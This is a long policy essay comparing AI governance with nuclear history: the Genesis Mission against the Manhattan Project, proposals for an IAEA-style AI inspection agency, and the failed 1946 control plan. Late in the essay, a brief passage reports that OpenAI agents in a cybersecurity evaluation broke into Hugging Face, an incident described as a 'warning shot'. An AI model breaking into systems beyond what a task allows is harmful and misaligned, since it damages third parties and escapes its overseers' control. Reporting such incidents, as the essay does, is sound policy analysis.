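The mission aims to apply AI to scientific research, whereas the commission had wanted to build AGI. The energy secretary must create an American Science and Security Platform, which will connect the government's supercomputers and research data with AI models for particular sciences. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, would test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The platform would also include robotic laboratories that AI can direct.

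The president's science adviser coordinates the mission across government, and Wright is responsible for carrying it out at the Energy Department. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former IBM executive, leads the work. The order gave Wright these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify the computing resources available |
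| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others |
| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Report to the president, and then every year |

Most of these tasks produce a list, a plan or a review. The August deadline is the only one for a working system, and Wright only had to "seek" to demonstrate it if money was available. An executive order can't supply that money, because only Congress can appropriate it.

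### The first year

The Department of Energy announced its first $320 million of Genesis Mission awards in December 2025, largely for projects at national laboratories (Clare Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). By July 2026 the mission had become a $5 billion effort with several federal agencies contributing (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). That month the department selected nearly 300 projects. It added 18 awards in October, bringing the first year's total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

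Companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also pledged AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, values them at $2.4 billion in total. Unlike cash, the credits have a value that depends on what the companies charge for their own services, and they may also win the companies future customers.

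By late 2026 the mission had many projects under way, but its leader, Gil, still wanted better computers and more secure funding. In June he said that it needed "a new generation of AI supercomputers" (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026). He also told Axios that he wanted Congress to spend more on research and write the mission into law (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). Critics pointed out that the administration was cutting federal science agencies at the same time. In November Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Clare Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). If those reports are right, part of the $5 billion is existing science funding rather than new money.

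### How the two programmes differ

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build an atomic bomb, at first to beat Germany to it | Double the productivity of American research within a decade |
| End point | A working bomb, which scientists tested in July 1945 | No single end point; officials update the list of challenges every year |
| Customer | The US military | Scientists, federal agencies and companies |
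| Secrecy | Nearly total, even towards most of Congress | A public programme with some classified work |
| Ownership | Federal plants and control of patents | Federal laboratories and data, with privately owned AI models and chips |
| Workforce | About 125,000 at its peak | Existing laboratories with over 40,000 scientists, plus universities and companies |
| Sites | New sites, chiefly Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos | 17 existing national laboratories, plus cloud computing |
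| Money | About $2 billion by the end of 1945 | About $5 billion as of July 2026 |

The most important difference may be that the Genesis Mission has no clear end point. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the test bomb exploded, but it's much harder to tell whether research has become twice as productive. Gil has set more specific targets, including error-free quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Even if scientists reached them, it would be hard to know how much of the progress was due to Genesis.

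The two projects also differ in their customers. An army at war will take a weapon at almost any price, but a fusion plant has to compete with other sources of electricity. Discussing earlier calls for an energy crash programme, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) points out that new energy technology has to be commercially viable, which was never a goal of the bomb project or the moon landings. Some of Genesis's most ambitious targets also have to be commercially viable.

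In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, the Chinese commentator Zhang Zhipeng (2025) argues that the American state owned the "engine of innovation" in the 1940s, but under Genesis it buys technology that it doesn't control. He also counts six uses of "subject to available appropriations" in the order, which he takes as a sign that Trump announced a mission without funding it.

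The count is correct, but the word "tenant" goes too far. The government still owns the national laboratories, their supercomputers and what the order describes as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. Zhang quotes the instruction to identify resources "available through industry partners" but leaves out the federal computers listed earlier in the same sentence. The Manhattan Project also depended on private companies such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Zhang's description fits the most advanced AI models and chips better, because private companies own the designs and can sell them to anyone the law allows.

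### Comparing the money

The United States now produces a little over $30 trillion a year. Taking $31 trillion as a round figure, the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4% would be

0.004 × $31 trillion = $124 billion a year.

| Spending | Amount | Share of a $31 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled to today's economy | $124 billion | 0.4% |
| Genesis Mission, if the agencies spent it all in one year | $5 billion | 0.016% |
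| Companies' tools and credits for Genesis | $2.4 billion | 0.008% |
| Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google in 2025 | at least $350 billion | 1.1% |

Even if all $5 billion were spent in one year, Genesis would amount to about a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak effort. The four companies spent nearly three times that peak and about 70 times the Genesis figure, although their total includes things other than AI data centres.

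Adjusting only for inflation makes the gap look smaller. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Alex Wellerstein (2013) converts the project's $2 billion into roughly $30 billion at 2012 prices, which is still six times the Genesis total. Share of output is a better measure of national effort, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s.

These figures support Wright's comparison better than Trump's. The American AI industry is spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but with private money and for private owners. Genesis is under government direction but is far smaller. Trump claimed only comparable "urgency and ambition", so the difference in size doesn't contradict him.

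### What the comparison gets right

Genesis does have a direct institutional link to the Manhattan Project. The wartime organisation became the Atomic Energy Commission, whose responsibilities passed to the Energy Department in 1977. Daniel Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly", but that the project's surviving institutions could help with AI. This is a reasonable argument for giving the job to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers, large scientific datasets and staff who are used to handling secrets.

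The industrial scale is similar too, at least if the comparison is with the AI industry as a whole. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, Oak Ridge cost $1.19 billion up to the end of 1945 and Hanford $390 million, while the physicists' laboratory at Los Alamos cost $74 million, about 4% of the total. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, describes the project as mostly engineering and says it used a sizable fraction of the country's electricity. Today's AI developers also need enormous buildings, specialised equipment and a great deal of power, which helps explain Wright's interest in energy.

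Supporters can also point to parallel development. The wartime managers did not know which way of producing bomb material would work, so they paid for several at once. They spent $512 million on a gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, $478 million on an electromagnetic one and $16 million on a thermal diffusion plant, and also built the plutonium reactors at Hanford. These methods were alternative routes to the same product, so one success could make up for a failure elsewhere. Genesis also spreads its money widely, but over different problems, so a breakthrough in new materials wouldn't make up for a failure in fusion.

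### The objections

The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argue that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of conditions that AI lacks. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, list five of them:

- Scientists had worked out most of the necessary physics before the project began.
- The technical problem was narrow and well defined.
- Refugees from Europe had helped to bring an unusual number of experts to one country, and the war put them to work on one goal.
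- The government provided almost unlimited money.
- Fear of a Nazi bomb made everyone hurry.

They wrote around 2019, and their point about money is out of date for the industry, though it still holds for Genesis. Their scientific argument has also weakened. They thought it risky to invest heavily in AI while nobody understood the principles of intelligence, but companies have since built very capable systems without that understanding.

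The point about a narrow problem holds up best. Martin and Halina focused on AGI, but they also say that if people aimed for more specialised systems instead, there would be no overarching project to compare with the Manhattan Project, only many separate ones to judge case by case. That describes Genesis, with its 297 projects, fairly well. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* calls the programme a big bet on America's institutional capacity to coordinate, which is a different challenge from building one device.

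They do accept one similarity, which is that making a technology work isn't the same as managing it well afterwards. The people who built the bomb had little say over its use.

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects that people who are uncertain about the present choose historical stories with reassuring endings, and that they talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Trump's order supports this reading, since it calls the project "instrumental to our victory in World War II" and doesn't mention what the bombs did.

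Tooze's other objection is about who pays for a technology, who profits from it and who can stop it. In a *Financial Times* column, available in Arabic in *Al Bayan*, Tooze describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-led industrial policy. AI came from private companies that built search engines and advertising systems, and its leading figures are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. Tooze also cites a colleague's point that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas halting AI development might.

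This difference matters for policy because a government can end its own project by cutting off the funding, whereas stopping a private boom could hurt investors, pension funds and tax revenue. The objection works well against Wright's claim that the AI race as a whole is a second Manhattan Project, but less well against Genesis, which Congress could cancel without much effect on the markets. Tooze also acknowledges that private contractors profited from the later nuclear arms race and lobbied to keep it going. The Cold War arms industry may therefore be a closer match for today's AI companies than wartime Los Alamos.

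### Copying the Human Genome Project instead

In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Lilian Coral (2024) of New America, a Washington think tank, calls the comparison with nuclear weapons counterproductive and recommends the Human Genome Project as a model. In that project, scientists from several countries sequenced almost all human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Coral wants universities, national laboratories and companies around the world to work together on AI's benefits instead of "hoarding access".

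The Energy Department helped to start the Human Genome Project too, so officials could have taken either precedent from its own history. The two precedents lead to quite different policies. Copying the Manhattan Project means concentrating money in a national team and keeping the results from rivals. The genome scientists agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours, and their American funders set aside part of the budget to study ethical and legal problems. China, the rival in most American versions of the Manhattan analogy, was a partner that sequenced about 1% of the genome. Under the genome analogy, the blame also falls on whoever is keeping the technology to themselves rather than on a foreign competitor.

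In some ways Genesis already looks more like the genome project. The American share of that project cost about $2.7 billion at 1991 prices, or somewhat over $6 billion today, which is close to the Genesis figure. Both programmes spread civilian research over many institutions, and Trump's order directs his science adviser to look for opportunities for international collaboration. But the order also requires strict vetting of users and controls on data, so the platform will be less open than the genome databases.

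Coral's analogy also has weaknesses. The genome project had a clear end point, which AI research lacks. Its only major private competitor was Celera, and public laboratories could keep up with that company. Private companies own the leading AI models, and a public consortium couldn't make them share. Openness also carries different risks, because a published DNA sequence is mostly useful to researchers, whereas criminals could use a powerful AI model as soon as they had a copy.

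Martin and Halina prefer a comparison with the electrical grid. Private companies began building the grid piece by piece while people argued over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. That precedent suggests rules and common standards more than a large research programme.

Neither alternative has caught on as widely. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes that people have compared AI with at least fifty other things, but thinks the nuclear comparison has "won out".

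### A Manhattan Project for everything

The comparison appeals partly because "a new Manhattan Project" was already a stock phrase. Wellerstein, whom Jogalekar quotes, found that somebody called for one almost every week, for causes including cancer, AIDS, solar power, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting the island of Manhattan from rising seas. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wanted a Manhattan Project to undo nuclear weapons, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Martin and Halina mention a former official of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who thought it would probably take one to give an AI system the competence of a three-year-old.

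These causes have almost nothing in common except that their supporters consider them urgent and want more money for them. Few supporters would want the secrecy, military control or isolated towns of the original Manhattan Project. When a politician uses the phrase, listeners therefore learn little about how the programme should work and have to look at the actual plan.

The plan for Genesis probably didn't depend on the Manhattan Project analogy. In July 2024, under President Biden, the Energy Department had already proposed a programme called FASST, which would use the laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI for science and national security. In the department's announcement of Genesis, Wright cited both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme.

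## The proposal for an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI

People who compare AI with the Manhattan Project are mostly thinking of how the United States built the atomic bomb. Others draw on what governments did afterwards to control it, and want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, based in Vienna, sends inspectors to check that countries are not secretly turning nuclear material into weapons.

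OpenAI's leaders made the idea prominent on 22 May 2023, when they published *Governance of superintelligence*. Chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how widely developers released them. They thought that tracking computing power and electricity use might make this practical. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of the rules first, and individual countries could then put them into law.

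Weaker models would need no licences or audits of this kind, because the three men thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. The proposal therefore applied only to systems that had not yet been built, which excluded all of OpenAI's products at the time.

### Extinction and nuclear war

Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, along with Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and many leading academics.

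Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, took the signatories to mean that AI was as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war. The signatories had claimed a little less, since they ranked priorities without estimating how likely extinction was. But the comparison with nuclear war favoured an international remedy, because if a mistake in one country could kill everyone, no country can protect itself by regulating only its own companies. A comparison with pandemics would have suggested the World Health Organization as a model, but the IAEA looks much stronger, at least at first glance, because the WHO can't send investigators into a country without that country's consent.

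António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. His advisory body on AI was more cautious in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments and deferred the question of a body with verification powers. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the report with helping to bring about both the panel and the meetings. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, but neither the meetings nor the panel have the power to carry out inspections.

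In 2025 Hassabis suggested an international research centre for the last stages of AGI development, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Alongside it, a body like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. Lawfare compares his idea with the "Island model" of Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. Under that model, countries would jointly research superintelligence in one highly secure facility.

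### What the nuclear agency can do

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it began work in 1957. Under its statute, it helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes such as electricity and medicine, and checks that they don't use this help to make weapons. At first its inspectors could visit only projects that the agency had assisted or that governments had volunteered for inspection.

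The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, greatly extended the reach of international nuclear inspections. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

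Inspection works a bit like auditing a warehouse. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and reports what comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They then work out how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

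If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, it should have 530 kg left. If inspectors find 526 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. That could be theft or measurement error, because nobody can measure the material in a large plant perfectly. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb.

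If inspectors suspect cheating, they report to the director general, who takes the matter to a board of member governments. The board can demand a remedy, withdraw the agency's assistance and refer the country to the UN Security Council. The agency can't impose sanctions or use force. Action by the Security Council can be vetoed by any of its five permanent members, which are the same five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets keep nuclear weapons.

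A determined government can defy the International Atomic Energy Agency. North Korea joined it in 1974, later expelled inspectors and left in 1994, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*. Quartz also reports that the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, warned in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

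Iran shows a different limit, which is that inspectors can only supply information and governments still have to decide what to do with it. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and a day later Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Altman and his co-founders thanked in their 2023 proposal, concludes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that a similar body for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises. He isn't against the idea, and thinks such a body should know where the biggest data centres are and be able to inspect them.

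### From 1945 to 1997

The agency's worst failure was in Iraq, which had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. Inspectors checked the material Iraq declared and found it in order, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at a site the inspectors visited regularly. One of its methods was the electromagnetic process that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider access.

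In response, the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Signing is voluntary, but governments that accept the protocol must declare more of their nuclear activities, including mining, research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, which may contain traces of secret work.

| Year | Event | Years since 1945 |
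|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 0 |
| 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy | 1 |
| 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an atomic agency | 8 |
| 1957 | The IAEA begins work | 12 |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 23 |
| 1970 | The treaty takes effect | 25 |
| 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret programme | 46 |
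| 1997 | The board approves the Model Additional Protocol | 52 |

It took 12 years from 1945 to create the IAEA, and its powers were modest. It took 52 years to agree the 1997 protocol, which gave inspectors a good way to look for nuclear activities that governments had not declared. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that AI might conceivably outperform experts in most fields within ten years. If an AI agency followed the IAEA's timeline, starting from their proposal that year, it would open in 2035 and get its version of the protocol in 2075.

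A new agency would not have to develop as slowly as the IAEA did. Cold War hostility caused much of the IAEA's delay, and the founders of a new agency could copy the 1997 rules on the first day. The IAEA took six years to change its rules after Iraq, and Altman seems to be aware of the problem. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the world might need something like an IAEA for AI, especially one that could "rapidly respond" to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*.

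### The plan that failed in 1946

The IAEA carries out most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. The authority OpenAI proposed for superintelligence projects would instead have to start by inspecting the countries leading in AI, which today are the United States and China. The closest precedent for this is an American plan from 1946, which never took effect.

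In January 1946 the secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out how to control atomic energy. Acheson relied on a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Robert Oppenheimer was the group's most influential scientist. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March, began from a problem that AI policy also faces: much of the work towards a weapon looks the same as peaceful work.

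The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. If countries owned uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with the output, and governments would compete to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed. The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Any national uranium enrichment plant would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for. Countries could still carry out safer activities, such as medical research.

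The plan also did not depend on every country's good intentions. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants of their own and perhaps a year to respond before it had built many bombs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added that violators would be punished swiftly and that no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and then negotiate controls.

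The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union was certain to veto the plan in the Security Council.

The order of steps in each plan was probably a greater obstacle than Baruch's ban on vetoes, which gave the Soviet Union a convenient reason to refuse. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before it knew whether the Soviet Union would let inspectors in. In August 1945 Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote. He might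 well have refused the Acheson-Lilienthal version too.

### What scholars take from the failure

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI. They find that radical schemes can win wide support when a technology is dangerous enough. In 1946 the American government formally offered to hand the atomic bomb to an international body, which would have sounded absurd two years earlier. They also find that such support can be fragile and cynical. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse and valued the plan mostly because it made the United States look generous.

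Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy also did harm. The general who had run the Manhattan Project thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed the Western allies had secured most of the world's good uranium. Few people had the information to contradict him. A government that expects to keep its lead for 20 years has less reason to compromise than one that expects to lose it in three. Zaidi and Dafoe think technical experts can be very influential but need political skill. They describe the policymaking as closer to muddling through than to grand strategy.

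In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, consider why nuclear control eventually worked as well as it did. They emphasise that countries broadly agreed about the danger, the technology depended on physical materials, and governments led its development. AI differs in each respect, so they think policymakers can't simply copy the nuclear institutions.

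The two works complement each other, but the failure of the 1946 negotiations on international control of atomic energy suggests that the RAND conditions are not sufficient. The bomb's power had already been demonstrated, governments owned all the important plants, and the bomb depended on a physical material, uranium. The negotiations still failed because neither side would go first. An AI agency might therefore need a way to settle who goes first as much as it needs a way to count chips.

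### The proposal in 2026

Altman's proposal has changed since 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June the heads of AI companies discussed an international forum for AI standards with leaders at the G7 summit, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman set out the idea in a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He proposed that the forum set standards, assess AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules".

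That last part brings the proposal closer to the real IAEA. Poorer countries accepted inspectors partly because they wanted reactors, training and medical isotopes, and the 2023 proposal had offered them no such bargain. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the new version, since it would be one of the suppliers. The offer also works best on countries without advanced AI of their own. China has its own and gives much of it away, so the promise of American models is unlikely to persuade Beijing to admit inspectors.

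Hassabis has turned to a domestic model. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds to police its own brokers under federal supervision. Developers of the most capable models would at first submit them voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States, and the body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis hopes international standards will grow out of this. By August he was moving away from running DeepMind day to day and using the change to press for independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026).

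Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares these plans with Amodei's, which is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and would let a federal agency block a release from the start. All three men want outside testing of the most powerful models and want the United States to set the terms, but only Altman still puts an international body at the centre of his plan.

In his last weeks in office at the United Nations, Guterres asked for something less specific than an IAEA. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for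 the lead. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He cited nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that people had come to trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

Guterres directed his demand at the companies, whereas OpenAI's use of the comparison blamed no one in particular. Altman and his co-founders presented superintelligence as more or less unstoppable, because costs were falling and more and more people were building it. Their proposed authority would police anyone who crossed the threshold.

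Nobody has founded an AI agency with inspectors, and the proposal has lost ground at the IAEA itself. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he was "not a big supporter" of what people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone claim to govern it all together. He preferred to agree on a few common criteria and work with the leading companies on minimum guarantees, as his agency works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom.

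Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General, said in September that the world should regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). China plans to create its own institution, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, so the world could end up with two rival bodies.

### Software, companies and disagreement about the risk

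The usual technical objection is that software is intangible. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI was practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users, and how easily AI spreads and becomes part of other systems.

An inspector who counted perfectly would notice if somebody had stolen 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, but not if somebody had copied a model's weights, because the owner would still have all of them. Supporters of an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI reply that it should count chips instead, which are physical, scarce and possibly AI's counterpart to uranium. Counting chips would help inspectors find large training projects before they finished, but it would do much less about a model that had already leaked.

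Private ownership of AI is a weaker objection than it first appears, because IAEA inspectors also visit privately owned reactors. The IAEA's agreements are with governments, which pass their obligations on to companies by law. An AI agency could work the same way if the main AI countries had such laws. Aviation may be a better model for overseeing companies, since international rules set the standards for airlines and aircraft makers while national regulators enforce them. Altman's forum reportedly borrows from both models (it-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence*).

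Private ownership creates more problems, involving trade secrets and pressure from investors. An inspector who examines a model closely enough to judge its dangers will also learn things that competitors would pay for. The company may also have investors to satisfy, whereas no uranium plant did in 1946.

People also disagree much more about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to continue at full speed. Guterres hopes that the UN's scientific panel will help by giving every country the same evidence. Shared evidence would make it harder for governments to talk past each other, but the Soviet and American delegates of 1946 already knew what an atomic bomb did without such a panel.

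In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence and verifying the ban in several ways. They believe the agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but concede that governments lack the political will. They also think delay is risky because new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. The annotations to a similar draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advise against starting with smaller steps that would only preserve the option of a ban. OpenAI's 2023 plan, by contrast, starts with voluntary measures.

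### Does control need a Hiroshima?

Sceptics often say that the world accepted nuclear controls because it had seen Hiroshima, and that AI has had no such disaster. If they are right, an AI agency will have to wait for a catastrophe, and by then it might be too late. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, therefore want governments to begin building an international agency now.

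Historians give reasons to doubt that Hiroshima did so much by itself. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway describes how its first effect on Moscow was to speed up work on the Soviet bomb. Britain tested its own weapon in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The American government spent much of the 1950s helping other countries acquire nuclear technology, and some of its officials hoped to treat small atomic weapons like conventional ones. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that opposition to using nuclear weapons grew gradually, partly through public protest.

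Later frights also mattered. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war in 1962. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The historian Francis Gavin also emphasises American self-interest. The United States used alliances, threats and treaties to try to stop the bomb from spreading. West Germany and Japan could more easily do without nuclear weapons because the United States had promised to defend them.

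This weakens the claim that only a catastrophe can produce controls, but it isn't very encouraging for an AI agency. If non-proliferation needed Hiroshima, several more scares, American pressure and a shared superpower interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, then supporters of an AI agency have more conditions to reproduce, and starting early might not substitute for them.

The AI incidents of 2026 are a partial test. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Fears about AI's hacking abilities had already led the Trump administration, which publicly favoured deregulation, to restrict or delay access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models twice that summer. Calls for a slowdown followed in September, and Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary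 code of conduct. At the Barbados summit, participants urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The incidents have changed what governments and companies talk about, and to some extent what they do at home. They have led to much less international action than the bombing of Hiroshima did. The UN set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, less than six months after the bombing, with American and Soviet support. More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, Guterres was still asking governments to start work on a framework. The smaller response is unsurprising, since the break-in killed nobody and most people could learn about it only from technical reports.

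### What the proposers gained

In May 2023, domestic AI rules were a nearer prospect than an international agency. The European Parliament was preparing its position on the AI Act, and the US Senate had just heard Altman testify. Two days after publishing the IAEA proposal, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. The following month, *Time* reported that the company had privately lobbied European officials for lighter obligations on systems like its own.

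Against that background, the proposal required little of OpenAI. It could make the company look responsible, and it drew attention towards future superintelligence and away from the products that legislators were trying to regulate. An agency would need a treaty between rival states, so OpenAI would not have to admit an inspector for years. The suspicion is that the company could safely support a strict regulator because nobody was about to create one. The proposal wasn't a plan to crush small competitors, since its threshold would also exempt most of their models.

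OpenAI's leaders had an answer in the proposal itself. They presented the agency as the end of a process that would start with companies and countries, and said that society's likely approaches to existing systems seemed appropriate. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* notes that Altman had also mentioned an IAEA-like regulator to the Senate, where he asked for a domestic licensing agency. If the worry is extinction, an international body is the natural remedy whether or not it suits the company, because a French or Californian law can't stop a dangerous project in another country.

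OpenAI's later conduct gives some support to both readings. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. This fits the suspicion that OpenAI always prefers a more distant regulator. By 2026, however, it was describing domestic law as a foundation for the international body. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praises newer safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the same laws among the building blocks of a national system.

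This is a better answer than the company could give in 2023, because the laws now exist and apply to it. But the criticism has changed too. Axios reports a fear of regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, and a start-up or an open-source project might not. Altman's forum would make failing certification more serious, because countries and companies outside it could lose access to the leading models.

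## Export controls that treat AI chips like uranium

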